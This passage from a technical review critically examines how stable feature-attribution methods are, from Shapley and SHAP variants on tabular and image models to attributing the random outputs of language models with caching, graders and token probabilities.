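Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, instead use "stability" to mean that a prediction stays the same when masked features are restored. They turn an explanation into a set of selected features, mask all the others, and then restore some of them without recomputing the scores.

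An explanation has hard stability with radius *r* if adding any *r* or fewer features leaves the prediction unchanged. Soft stability is the fraction of such additions that leave it unchanged. In one example, an image network recognised a loggerhead turtle from only the regions that LIME selected, but adding three more regions changed the prediction to "coral reef".

Checking every addition is impossible for large inputs, but estimating the fraction is easy. To be within ε of the true fraction with probability 1 − δ, Jin and colleagues need

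$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2}$$

random additions. For an error of 0.05 with 95% confidence, that is 738 model calls, whatever the number of features.

Despite its name, the certificate for hard stability does not rule out exceptions. If 299 random additions all preserve the prediction, this gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of additions would change it. With ten features selected out of 1,000 and a radius of three, there are about 162 million possible additions, so the 1% limit allows about 1.6 million exceptions. Since 99.7% of these additions contain exactly three features, a random sample would hardly ever test the effect of restoring a single feature.

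Soft stability is close to the sufficiency test and has the same weakness on trained networks. The prediction may have changed from turtle to coral reef because of how the network handles masked pictures. Jin and colleagues also show that averaging a classifier's predictions over random masks raises a lower bound on soft stability. If each feature stays unmasked with probability 0.5, a bound of 0.6 becomes 0.8. But the higher bound applies to the averaged classifier, which is a different model from the original.

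### Photographs with the same predicted class

*Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, 2026) compares the attribution maps for an original image and an edited copy only if the model predicts the same class for both. If a photograph of a boat is classified as a bridge after being rotated, the two maps explain different predictions and should look different. The study used about 70,000 images, four networks and five edits: a 15° rotation, a 20-pixel shift, increased brightness, random noise and JPEG compression. It reports that without the filter, up to 99% of the pairs would have involved different predictions.

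They say earlier stability measures lack the filter, although Agarwal and colleagues' definitions already require the predicted class to stay the same. The filter is also incomplete, because a classifier's confidence in "boat" can fall from 0.9 to 0.4 while "boat" remains the top answer. Relative output stability accounts for this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in logits.

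The study scores each pair of maps on structural similarity (whether local patterns match), rank correlation, and the overlap of their top 100 values out of 150,528. The published rank correlations are rescaled so that 0.5 means no correlation, but the table gives them on the usual scale. The table's values are for ImageNet photographs.

| Method | Structural similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 100 |
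|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Grad-CAM was also the most stable method on the other two datasets, partly because of its low resolution. On the convolutional networks, it produces a 7 by 7 grid and enlarges it to fit the image, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and a small displacement changes little. Integrated gradients has to reproduce 150,528 separate values. LIME's top-100 figure means very little, because a single region contains about 500 pixels with identical scores and the top 100 are chosen from them arbitrarily.

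Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also conclude that rotations and shifts destabilise explanations more than changes in brightness or noise do. However, they describe no step that rotates the second map back before the comparison. A 15° rotation moves a point that is 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels, so a map that correctly highlighted the boat in its new position would score lower.

The figures for how many pairs passed the filter are inconsistent. One table gives an average of 63.3% for ImageNet, but in another, the highest rates for the five edits in any setting are 88.1%, 0.6%, 9.0%, 94.4% and 11.7%, which average only 41%. The paper also reports that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, yet it lists some rates as 0.0%. For the MS COCO photographs, the researchers replaced each network's last layer with a new one for 80 classes and did no fine-tuning, so those predictions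 seem to come from random final weights. The filter is a sound idea, but these problems make the stability scores hard to rely on.

LIME and GradientSHAP draw random samples, so two runs on the same unedited photograph give different results. The design also doesn't measure this difference, so readers can't tell how much of the reported instability came from the edits.

### Rounding one person's age

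Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, includes this control. He trained a random forest to predict from 12 features whether a person earns more than $50,000. He then kept the forest fixed and explained its predictions for the same 120 people before and after replacing each person's age with the midpoint of a bin. He also reran each explainer on the original ages with new seeds to measure the noise floor, which is how much age's score changes when only the seed changes.

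| Age bins | KernelSHAP, change divided by noise floor | LIME, change divided by noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5 of equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10 of equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3 with equal numbers of people | 17 | 1.2 |
| 5 with equal numbers of people | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 with equal numbers of people | 2.4 | 0.10 |

The factor of 59 is high mainly because KernelSHAP's noise was just 0.00036. Age's score typically changed by only 0.0215, or about two percentage points of predicted probability. LIME's noise was about six times larger, and its response to the binning was mostly no bigger than the difference between two runs. Without the control, a researcher might have reported an effect that a user could not tell from noise.

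The forest also received different inputs in the two runs. With three bins of equal width, every age below about 41 becomes 29.2. Patel proved that KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores for the forest with this rounding step in front of it as for the original forest when the ages of the person and the baseline group are rounded. The scores for a 40-year-old therefore describe someone about 11 years younger, so a change in the scores is expected. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people, so checking the predictions alone would have missed most of the effect.

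LIME has no such equivalence. It fits a straight line in the original ages to a function that now changes in steps. Its samples spread far beyond the person being explained, so the line probably averages over several steps. Patel's design can't separate this explanation from two others: LIME is noisier, and any change in the output must show up in the Shapley values.

The order of the features hardly moved. The median rank correlation was 0.979 or higher in every condition, and the same three features usually stayed on top. But the correlation could hardly have been much lower. When one of 12 features moves two places and the two it passes each shift by one, the correlation is

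$$1 - \frac{6\,(2^2 + 1^2 + 1^2)}{12\,(12^2 - 1)} = 0.979$$

With 1,000 features, one could fall from first place to 101st between runs and the Spearman rank correlation could still be 0.9999. Comparing the top-ranked features from each run would reveal the fall.

Patel says the study does not establish that the pattern generalises, and one altered feature out of 12 supports no conclusion about high-dimensional models. The study's noise-floor measurement is worth adopting for models of any dimension, since it takes only a few extra runs.

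### New seeds for the explainer and for the model

Hwang and colleagues measured how much SHAP explanations vary when the input stays the same. They first kept one trained model fixed and drew five different samples of 100 baseline rows. They then kept the explainer's settings fixed and trained five models with different seeds. Each set of five runs gives ten pairs of explanations to compare for each person.

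On two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people, a new training seed generally changed the explanations more than new baseline rows did. The baseline rows had the larger effect on two datasets of about 45,000 people. A likely reason is that models trained on more data vary less from seed to seed, while the baseline still has only 100 rows.

Variation from baseline sampling and variation from retraining need different remedies, because using more baseline rows reduces the first but can't make two differently trained models agree. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, explanations of a neural network had different top-three features in 49% of pairs with 100 baseline rows and in 19% with 1,600. On the smallest dataset, using all 313 training rows as the baseline removed practically all the disagreement.

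Hwang and colleagues could isolate the baseline rows in this way on only three of the datasets, because those have at most ten features and KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition. The German Credit data has 16 features, and KernelSHAP sampled 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions with a seed that the researchers could not fully control. On that dataset, some disagreement remained even with the full training set as the baseline.

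The choice of measure affects how serious the problem looks. By Euclidean distance, hardly any pairs exceeded the researchers' threshold for serious disagreement. That threshold comes from dividing a total score of 0.4 among the features at random, which gives about 0.125 for ten features. On Give Me Some Credit, explanations were on average within 0.01 of the one computed from the full training set. The threshold was far too high to detect such differences, even though the top feature differed in 43% of pairs.

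The refused loan applicant in this report's opening section was an extreme case. Across five runs, none of that applicant's features ranked in the top three in more than three, and the feature for existing credit lines ranked anywhere from 2nd to 11th. For the median applicant in the same data, three features ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

Hwang and colleagues also ran one test with many inputs, using data from 420 heart patients with 278 features. They set KernelSHAP to give nonzero scores to only ten features. Two runs on the same patient typically agreed on about five of the ten, whereas two random selections of ten would share 0.4 features on average. The top feature differed in 34% to 38% of pairs of runs. KernelSHAP used only 1,024 coalitions, fewer than four per feature, so using more might have improved agreement considerably. The researchers caution that the test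 doesn't isolate the effect of dimension, because the dataset and setting were also different.

### More features than examples

Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoSHAP*, retrain the model on bootstrap samples, which are new training sets drawn from the original rows with replacement. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the rows, and the researchers compute SHAP values for those. They add up a feature's absolute scores in each run and rank the features by

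$$(1 - P_0)\,\frac{m^2}{s}$$

where P₀ is the share of runs in which the feature's total was zero, *m* is the median of its nonzero totals and *s* is the standard deviation. The formula favours features that are both strong and consistent. A feature with a median of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 100, while one with a median of 20 and a standard deviation of 8 scores only 50. The ranking is therefore a guide to which features one can count on, and a feature with twice the influence may come lower.

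They tested the method on simulated data with 600 examples and 1,000 features, ten of which carried real information about the label. With either 10 or 1,000 bootstrap runs, the method ranked eight of the ten informative features in the top 12. A single SHAP run on one ordinary train–test split ranked four in the top 12 according to the text, but the table shows five, with the fifth in 12th place. LIME ranked six in the top 12.

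The single run gave a score of zero to x₁, the strongest signal, but other numbers in the same table make this score doubtful. The total for x₁ was never zero in 1,000 bootstrap runs, and XGBoost's own importance measure ranked it fifth. The signal is also easy to find, since comparing the two classes' averages for x₁ should give a t-statistic of about 10, while the largest among 990 noise features would typically be 3.4. Eight of the ten signals should exceed 4 by the same calculation, so a simple t-test would probably do as well here as 1,000 retrained models.

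One unusual run is not enough to show how much bootstrapping helps. A fairer comparison would repeat the ordinary train–test procedure a hundred times and report the average number of signals found.

To justify using few runs, Xiang and colleagues rely on a theorem that a feature's total score is approximately normal, so its mean and standard deviation describe it well. The theorem assumes that a feature's scores for different examples are independent. In any one run, however, the same model produces all of them, so they are all zero if that model never uses the feature. The simulated totals still looked roughly normal for strong signals. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that another of the theorem's conditions fails for the real gene data discussed below.

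Xiang and colleagues trained XGBoost to distinguish two types of leukaemia, using three different splits of a dataset with 7,129 gene-expression measurements for each of 72 patients. All three models classified their test patients perfectly, but the models' top three genes differed substantially. A laboratory that investigated the top genes from one run might have chosen others if the split had been different.

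Perfect scores on so few patients don't prove that the models are equally good. If each test set had 15 patients, a model with a true accuracy of 82% would classify all of them correctly about one time in 20. But the gene lists probably differ because many genes separate the two types well and a boosted-tree model needs only a few of them. Each list may be a correct account of its own model.

### Why correlated features swap places

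Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of this instability is unavoidable. When features are collinear (strongly correlated), no ranking can be at once faithful (following the model's own scores), stable (unchanged when the model is retrained) and complete (putting every pair of features in order).

Suppose income and debt ratio are correlated and equally useful for predicting default. Depending on the seed, training may produce a model that relies more on income or one that relies more on debt ratio. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, and a stable ranking must use the same order for both models. That order is wrong for one of the models, so a complete and stable ranking can't be faithful to both.

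Caraker and colleagues call the proof deliberately simple. Their experiments include a test with 500 features, but the proof works for two features as well as for a thousand, so the impossibility doesn't depend on dimension. Wide tables do tend to contain more correlated pairs. Each model may still have a good ranking of its own. The conflict arises only because stability requires a single ranking for models that differ.

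They also calculate how unequal the two features' scores become in boosted trees. Suppose the first tree splits on income. If income and debt ratio have correlation ρ, a share 1 − ρ² of the variance in debt ratio is left for later trees to use. Assuming that splits follow this remaining signal and that scores are proportional to the number of splits, the ratio of the two scores is

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

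This gives a ratio of 2.0 at a correlation of ρ = 0.7 and 5.3 at ρ = 0.9, so one of two equally informative features can look five times as important as the other because a tree happened to pick it first. In experiments, the ratio instead followed 1/(1 − αρ²), where α reflects how much of the signal a single tree captures. If α were 0.5, the ratio at ρ = 0.9 would be 1.7.

Caraker and colleagues argue informally that the imbalance shrinks as trees are added to a random forest, whose trees don't build on each other. They also say the ratio is infinite at any positive correlation for Lasso, a linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero. That can't be true in general, because if the output is x₁ + x₂ and the correlation is 0.5, a lightly penalised Lasso keeps both features with nearly equal coefficients.

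The three describe themselves as independent researchers, and their title page names no journal or conference. In place of peer review, they offer 305 theorems and lemmas checked by Lean, a program that verifies proofs. Lean confirms that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but it can't confirm that real boosted trees split in the assumed proportions. The impossibility proof assumes only that retraining can reverse the order of two features, so it is much more secure than the ratios.

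Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. They consider this a lower bound because their test had limited power to detect instability. In the abstract they describe the result as "attribution instability", but in the introduction they make the much stronger claim that the most important feature changes. A table with 20 features has 190 pairs of features, so if one unstable pair is enough to count, the 68% could include datasets whose leading features never change. The result is evidence that some reordering is common, but not that most published top features are arbitrary.

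### What an average over models explains

Caraker and colleagues' remedy, called DASH, is to train many models and average their SHAP importances. Features that remain too close to separate are reported as tied. If the true gap between two features is Δ and the gap varies between models with standard deviation σ, they recommend at least

$$M = 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

models, which keeps the chance of the wrong order to about 5%. When the gap equals the noise, three models are enough. When it is a tenth of the noise, it takes 271. They also say that 25 models reduce reversals to below 1%, but by the same reasoning this requires a gap of at least about half the noise.

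Averaging SHAP scores over many explainer seeds on one model brings them closer to that model's Shapley values. Averaging over retrained models instead brings them closer to what the data and training procedure produce on average, so it doesn't give a more accurate explanation of the original model. Suppose model A outputs 2x₁ and model B outputs 2x₂. With both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, their scores are (2, 0) and (0, 2). The average, (1, 1), is wrong for both models, and including more models of the same two kinds wouldn't correct it.

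Xiang and colleagues' image experiment shows how combining attribution maps from retrained networks can hide a fault in one of them. They trained an image network on 50 bootstrap samples of a set of small photographs and explained its predictions for a picture of a ship. In one run, the highest score was on the water, and in another the highest scores were on the ship. The combined map highlights the ship, and they concluded from it that the prediction rests mainly on the ship's body. If the network in use is the one with the highest score on the water, it may have learned to recognise ships by the sea around them, and an auditor would not see this in the combined map.

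Treating every difference between retrained models' explanations as noise assumes that the individual model doesn't matter. This is reasonable for the leukaemia data, because the laboratory is using XGBoost only to find genes related to the disease, and a gene that appears in one run out of ten is a poor candidate. But the average still shows only which genes this kind of model tends to use, and a biologically important gene can score low if it has a close substitute.

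The loan applicant's situation is different because one particular model refused the loan. If that model relied on income, a letter that cites income is correct, even if retraining can swap income and debt ratio, which Caraker and colleagues argue makes the letter's main reason a coin flip. A letter based on an average over 25 other models could give a reason that played no part in the decision. The applicant can still legitimately complain that the lender chose between equally good models by an arbitrary seed, and that another choice might have led to a different reason or even a different decision. A more stable explanation wouldn't answer that complaint, because it is about how the lender makes decisions.

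A lender could remove the conflict by making decisions with the average of the 25 models. Shapley values are linear, so averaging the models' signed scores for an applicant gives exactly the explanation of the averaged model, provided all the scores use the same baseline and output scale. In the example above, (1, 1) is the correct explanation of (A + B)/2, which outputs x₁ + x₂.

DASH and RoSHAP scores don't have this property because both methods take absolute values before combining models. If income adds 0.3 to an applicant's score in one model and subtracts 0.3 in another, its effect in the averaged model is zero, but the average of the absolute values is 0.3. The lender would have to keep the signs and run 25 models for every application. Running that many models takes little compute for boosted trees but is rarely practical for large neural networks, whose owners may be unable to afford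 even a second training run.

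## Explaining models whose outputs are random

The credit models and image classifiers in the previous section return the same number whenever they receive the same input, but a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. If someone removes a sentence from the prompt and the answer changes, the removal may not have caused the change.

### Where the noise comes from

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token and then picks one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. Simulators of epidemics or traffic use random numbers to determine who meets whom, and a game-playing agent may follow a random policy, which gives each action a probability. Computing Shapley values requires a number for every coalition, and when the output is text, that number often comes from a second language model, whose grades can vary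 and add more noise.

Setting the temperature to zero removes most, but not all, of this randomness. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) explains that graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding and slightly shifts the token probabilities. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rounding also depends on which other requests the server is handling, and that this can change the length of an answer.

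### One output or the average output

Suppose a medical chatbot answers "flu" 60% of the time and "cold" 40% of the time when the prompt contains the word "fever", and gives each answer half the time when the word is removed. The word therefore raises the chance of "flu" by 10 percentage points. Someone who compares one answer from each prompt will see different diagnoses half the time, and can't measure the 10-point effect from that single comparison.

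An auditor who asks whether the chatbot relies on fever wants to know how fever affects the expected output, and estimating that effect requires many draws or direct access to the probabilities. A patient who received the answer "flu" may want to know what led to that particular answer. The log-probability of a fixed answer, which is also used for long prompts, can explain a single draw like this.

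Another way is to reuse the same random numbers in both runs. This works well for many simulators because a given random number can play the same role in both runs. If the two outputs then have a correlation of 0.9, their difference has only a tenth of the variance it would have with independent random numbers. Averaging the differences over many sets of random numbers gives the effect on the expected output. With text, the benefit is often small because the two answers diverge once one token differs.

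### What the noise costs

Averaging out noise takes more samples as features are added. Suppose *d* sentences in a prompt share a total effect Δ equally, so each adds Δ/*d* to the expected output whichever others are present. A single output has standard deviation σ, and we want a standard error of half a sentence's effect, or Δ/(2*d*).

Leave-one-out compares the average of *n* outputs for the full prompt with the average of *n* outputs for the prompt without one sentence. The difference has variance 2σ²/*n*, so we need

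$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}} = \frac{\Delta}{2d} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{8\sigma^2 d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

draws for each of the *d* + 1 versions of the prompt.

A balanced regression design instead removes about half of the sentences in every call. Each sentence is present in half of the *N* calls, and each pair of sentences is present together in a quarter of them, so the effects of the other sentences cancel. A sentence's score is the average of *N*/2 outputs minus the average of the other *N*/2, which has variance 4σ²/*N*. The same standard error therefore takes

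$$N = \frac{16\sigma^2 d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

calls in all. The table uses σ = 0.1 and Δ = 1.

| Sentences | Leave-one-out, equal draws | Leave-one-out, more draws of the full prompt | Balanced regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 70 | 16 |
| 100 | 80,800 | 48,400 | 1,600 |
| 1,000 | 80 million | 43 million | 160,000 |

The number of draws per version grows as *d*² because each effect shrinks as 1/*d*. Leave-one-out needs a further factor of about *d* because a call without sentence 7 provides information only about sentence 7, whereas every call in the regression contributes to all *d* scores. Every leave-one-out comparison uses the full prompt, so the third column gives it √*d* times as many draws as each shortened prompt, which nearly halves the total for long prompts.

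Even these budgets are too small to rank the sentences. If 100 sentences are equally important, each has a true effect of 0.01, estimated with a standard error of 0.005. The estimates would typically range from about −0.003 to 0.023, so some sentences would look far more important than others by chance.

A yes-or-no answer is even noisier. If both answers are about equally likely, σ is 0.5 and every count in the table becomes 25 times larger. When the model's probability of "yes" is available, a single call gives the expected output without repeated sampling.

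The regression's advantage depends on the assumption that the effects of sentences are additive. Interactions between sentences act as extra noise in the fit, and sampling the same shortened prompt again does not reduce this noise. With random masks, using each call to test a new mask is therefore better than repeating an old one. The regression also measures effects in prompts with half of their sentences missing, where the model may behave differently than it does on the full prompt.

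Explaining a long prompt takes far fewer model calls if only a few sentences matter. Suppose ten of 1,000 sentences each add 0.1 and the rest add nothing. A regression needs just over 1,000 calls to fit all the scores, which gives a standard error of about 0.006. Leave-one-out needs about 8,000 calls for a standard error of 0.05.

### Fresh draws and stored draws

The same coalition appears in the Shapley value formulas for several features. If the model's outputs are random, software can either run the model again each time the coalition appears or store the first output and reuse it. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) compares the two approaches.

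With two features, the scores are

$$\phi_A = \tfrac12[v(A)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(AB)-v(B)]$$
$$\phi_B = \tfrac12[v(B)-v(\varnothing)] + \tfrac12[v(AB)-v(A)]$$

When the two scores are added, v(A) and v(B) each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel if each is a single stored number. If the software reruns the model for every term, the two values of v(A) will usually differ, and the scores no longer add up to v(AB) − v(∅). Naudot and colleagues prove that rerunning the model removes this guarantee for any number of features, and that caching its outputs restores it.

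Caching does not make any single score less noisy. Feature *i*'s formula uses each of the 2^d coalitions exactly once, either as a coalition that contains *i* or as one that does not. No stored output is therefore reused within a single score. If each draw has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the variance is the same with or without caching:

$$\text{Var}(\phi_i) = \frac{2\sigma^2}{d^2}\sum_{s=0}^{d-1}\binom{d-1}{s}^{-1}$$

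For ten features, this gives the following results.

| | Fresh draws | One stored draw per coalition | Ten draws per coalition, average stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 10,240 | 1,024 | 10,240 |
| Standard deviation of one score | 0.22σ | 0.22σ | 0.07σ |
| Standard deviation of the sum of scores | 0.68σ | 1.41σ | 0.45σ |
| Scores add up to the recorded total | No | Yes | Yes |

With one stored draw per coalition, the scores add up exactly, but the total they add up to comes from only two noisy outputs. The sum of the fresh-draw scores is usually closer to the expected total, but computing them takes ten times as many calls. With the same number of calls as fresh draws, storing an average for each coalition works better than either method. Naudot and colleagues say that repeated sampling reduces noise without restoring the correct sum. That is true if each feature's formula uses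 its own new averages, but not if all the formulas share the stored ones.

Four of the 1,024 calls account for 86% of the noise variance in a given feature's score: those for the empty prompt, the full prompt, the feature alone, and everything except the feature. Across ten features, these amount to 22 different prompts. Running each of them nine more times adds 198 calls and cuts the standard deviation of a score from 0.22σ to 0.10σ.

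Naudot and colleagues also warn that caching can make the model look less random than it is. A user who reopens the explanation sees the same scores, although new draws might have ranked the features differently.

### Does a useless feature still get zero?

Naudot and colleagues report that all the methods they study, including the one with fresh draws, satisfy Shapley's condition that useless features score zero. Their proof assumes that adding such a feature leaves the observed output unchanged in every coalition, and they state that the guarantee is conditional on that observation.

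A feature can fail this test even if it has no effect on the model's probabilities. With ten features, there are 512 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they include a given feature. Even if each pair had a 99% chance of producing matching outputs, the chance that all 512 matched would be about 0.6%. The useless feature would therefore almost always get a nonzero score, typically about 0.22σ in size. Caching does not help, because the prompts with and without the feature are cached separately, and any random difference between their outputs becomes part of the explanation.

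A useless feature's score averages zero over many repetitions, but in any one explanation, small scores and their order may reflect only noise.

Naudot and colleagues asked OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to diagnose patients from lists of 4 to 10 symptoms, at a temperature of 0.2. They defined the value of a coalition of symptoms as the similarity between the model's answer to that coalition and one of its answers to the full list. They used Shapley values computed from fresh draws as the gold standard and measured how closely other methods agreed with them. Across different numbers of symptoms, agreement was steadiest for the cached version of Shapley values and fluctuated for leave-one-out.

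The gold standard is also a single noisy estimate. When the fresh and cached versions use the same reference answer, they estimate the same expected scores, so any difference between them is noise. Leave-one-out scores differ both because of noise and because the method defines contribution differently. The experiment measured how well the methods agreed on one model with few features, but we can't determine from it which set of scores was closest to the noise-free values.

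The reference answer is also random. If the model happened to answer "flu" to the full list, the scores describe what kept later answers close to "flu". A different first answer could have changed every score, even with perfect estimates of everything else.

### Noise from writing and noise from grading

*Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses Shapley values to measure how much each source contributes to a summary, so that a search engine or shop could pay the people who wrote the sources. In a test on Amazon reviews, GPT-4o summarised every subset of eight reviews for each query and graded each summary from 0 to 10 for how much relevant information it covered.

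Writing the summaries accounted for about 53% of the output variance, and grading them for about 47%. Ye and Yoganarasimhan averaged four grades per summary to reduce the grading noise. This takes 1,275 calls for 255 subsets and costs about $1.30 per query.

If the percentages refer to one summary with one grade, averaging four grades leaves 65% of the variance (0.53 + 0.47/4), because extra grades can't reduce the 53% that comes from writing the summary. Writing two summaries and grading each once would leave 50% and take four calls per subset instead of five. Four grades per summary is the best use of a budget only if a summary costs at least 14 times as much as a grade.

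The remaining noise could affect payments. For a question about the quality of a game controller, the eight reviews received values of 1.83, 1.61, 1.58, 1.44, 1.25, 0.59, 0.53 and 0.17. With eight features and independent noise, the difference between two Shapley values has a standard deviation of 0.32σ, where σ is now the standard deviation of the noise in a subset's average grade. The gap between 1.61 and 1.58 would be at least twice its standard deviation only if σ were below about 0.05 points on the ten-point scale. The gap between 1.25 and 0.59 would be at least twice its standard deviation even if σ were one point.

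Repeating only the grading step can miss variation caused by the answer's wording. In an experiment in *MaxShapley* (Patel, Zhou and Fanti, 2025), a language model graded two answers that both said the writer Connie May Fowler was a memoirist and cited the same two books. One answer got 0.3 and the other 1.0 in all ten runs. The grader had no measurable noise on a fixed text, but it was so sensitive to wording that its grades would vary widely if the answer were regenerated. Repeated grading of the same text would therefore make a coalition's value look precise when it was not.

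#### Grading each source against each claim

MaxShapley avoids rewriting the answer. A language model splits the original answer into key points and grades how well each source supports each point, from 0 to 1. The value of a set of sources is

$$v(S) = \sum_j w_j \max_{i\in S} s_{ij}$$

where s_{ij} is source *i*'s support for point *j* and w_j is the weight of that point. The Shapley values then follow from sorting the grades, with no further model calls.

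Suppose three sources support the only key point with grades of 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0. All three sources cover the first 0.3, so each gets 0.1. The two stronger sources split the next 0.4, and the strongest alone gets the last 0.3. The scores are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to 1.0.

On MuSiQUE, a set of questions that require several facts, the sources MaxShapley ranked highest had an overlap of 0.88 with those that human annotators marked as relevant, where 1 means identical sets. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens needed for the full calculation, which rewrites and grades an answer for every subset of sources. On two other datasets, MaxShapley matched the annotators better than the full calculation did, although the full calculation's grader could see a correct reference answer when the dataset had one. Patel and colleagues suggest that the grader's sensitivity to wording hurt the full calculation.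 That is plausible, but agreement with annotators does not measure stability directly.

The local grades still depend on the order of the sources. In a test with 30 questions, the overlap was 0.12 higher when the relevant sources came first than when the order was random. Patel and colleagues therefore shuffle the sources before each call. Shuffling turns a consistent bias into noise, which averages out over many questions but stays in the scores for a single question.

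Unlike a removal test, MaxShapley finds the sources that support the answer, whether or not they caused it. Publishers may want to be paid for that support.

The other methods in the comparison gave irrelevant sources tiny nonzero scores even at a temperature of zero, as expected from the argument about useless features. Patel and colleagues set those methods' scores to zero when they fell below 0.05 and rescaled the rest. With six sources, an equal share is 0.17, so the cutoff removes only weak contributors. With 100 sources, an equal share is 0.01, so it could remove every source that mattered. A cutoff based on the measured noise would adapt to the number of sources.

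### Calculating with token probabilities

Shilpika and colleagues explain one draw without sampling any new text. They keep the response *r* fixed but don't delete the token they are scoring. They average over everything that could have stood in its place. The score of the token at position μ is

$$A_\mu = \log\frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_{t} P(r \mid p \text{ with } t \text{ at } \mu)\,B(t)}$$

where *p* is the prompt and B(t) is the probability that token *t* would appear at that position, given the rest of the prompt. Both come from the model's own token probabilities. A negative score means that the response would have been more likely, on average, with the replacements.

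Suppose a response has a probability of 0.6 with the actual word and 0.2 with the only plausible alternative. If the rest of the prompt makes the two words equally likely, the response's average probability is 0.4 and the score is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the rest of the prompt makes the actual word 99% likely, the average is 0.596 and the score drops to 0.007, even though the response depends on the word just as strongly. The score can't exceed log(1/B), where B is the probability of the actual word given the rest of the prompt, so a word that readers could easily guess from its context always gets a low score.

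Each score applies to one response, and the scores for another response to the same prompt can be quite different. For randomly sampled text, Shilpika and colleagues ran each prompt 500 times and explained the most frequent response. To describe the whole distribution, one could average the score over responses drawn from the model's full probabilities. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, between the responses with the actual token and those with a random replacement. It is never negative and is zero only if replacing the token leaves the distribution unchanged.

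Eliminating the sampling noise takes a lot of computing. The sum runs over the entire vocabulary at every position, so a 40-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens require about two million evaluations of the response. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most likely replacements. They also had to make their graphics processors calculate repeatably, which slowed the work further. Users of a company's chatbot usually can't control the processors this way or see all the probabilities.

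The tests covered eight models with at most 1.7 billion parameters and seven short prompts. In most comparisons on four faithfulness measures, the method did better than five others or came close to the best. Seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking, and the results provide little evidence about long prompts.

### When the uncertainty has a formula

Some models include uncertainty in their predictions. A Gaussian process returns a normal distribution for each input instead of a single number. The distribution is narrow near the training data and wide where data are scarce. In *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*, Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues (2025) calculate Shapley values for such models without sampling.

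In this setting, the value of each coalition is a random variable, and the Shapley formula turns these variables into a random score for each feature. Mohammadi and colleagues write the score as

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \ni i}\frac{\mu(T)}{|T|}$$

where μ(T) is the part of the output that belongs jointly to the features in *T* and to no smaller set. Each feature gets an equal share of every part it belongs to. Sums of jointly normal variables are themselves normal, so the scores have a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance.

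The covariance matters. Suppose feature 1 has a separate effect with a standard deviation of 0.1 and an interaction with feature 2 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its score is the separate effect plus half the interaction. If the two are independent, the score has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{0.1^2 + (0.2/2)^2} = 0.14$$

If they have a correlation of −0.5, it is only 0.10, because errors in the two parts partly cancel. This can happen when the data determine the total effect well but not how much of it is an interaction.

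Calculating attributions directly would require evaluating every subset of features, which is impossible for 100 inputs. Mohammadi and colleagues instead use a recursive formula for Gaussian processes built as a sum of separate effects and interactions. The number of steps is proportional to *d*², where *d* is the number of features. The method is exact for these models, but it does not extend to language models, whose output distributions have no such formula.

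The uncertainty here also has a different cause, which is that the training data do not fully determine the true function. Running the fitted Gaussian process again gives the same distribution every time, and only more training data would narrow it. For a chatbot, more calls give a more precise estimate of its average output but do not show whether the chatbot is right.

### Measuring the noise floor

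When no formula exists, a researcher can repeat the entire attribution and see how much the scores change. The age-rounding experiment described earlier measured its noise floor by changing the explainer's random seed. For a random model, the second run also needs new outputs, new grades and, if the method samples coalitions, new coalitions. It has to start with an empty cache, or the software will return the stored outputs and the noise will appear to be zero.

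The energy study by Luo and colleagues is a good template for the design, although it explains electricity use rather than predictions. A server processes many chatbot requests together, and its graphics processor reports only their total energy use, which Luo and colleagues wanted to divide fairly among the requests. For groups of eight requests, they ran all 255 subsets, measured the energy each used and calculated the Shapley values. The full study, which included larger groups with sampled subsets, took 529,513 runs.

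Luo and colleagues also decided in advance which changes in energy use to count. Removing one request can slightly alter the arithmetic for the others and make their answers longer or shorter, which changes the energy use. They kept every answer at its original length in all subsets of requests, so that accidental changes in the length of one request's answer were not attributed to another request. Someone explaining a chatbot's answer has to make similar decisions about the reference answer, the grader and the order of the documents.

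To compare an estimate φ̂ with the measured Shapley values, they used

$$\frac{\sum_i |\hat\phi_i - \phi_i|}{v(\text{all requests})}$$

which expresses the total error as a share of the energy to be divided. The same formula gives a noise floor if φ̂ comes from a second complete set of measurements.

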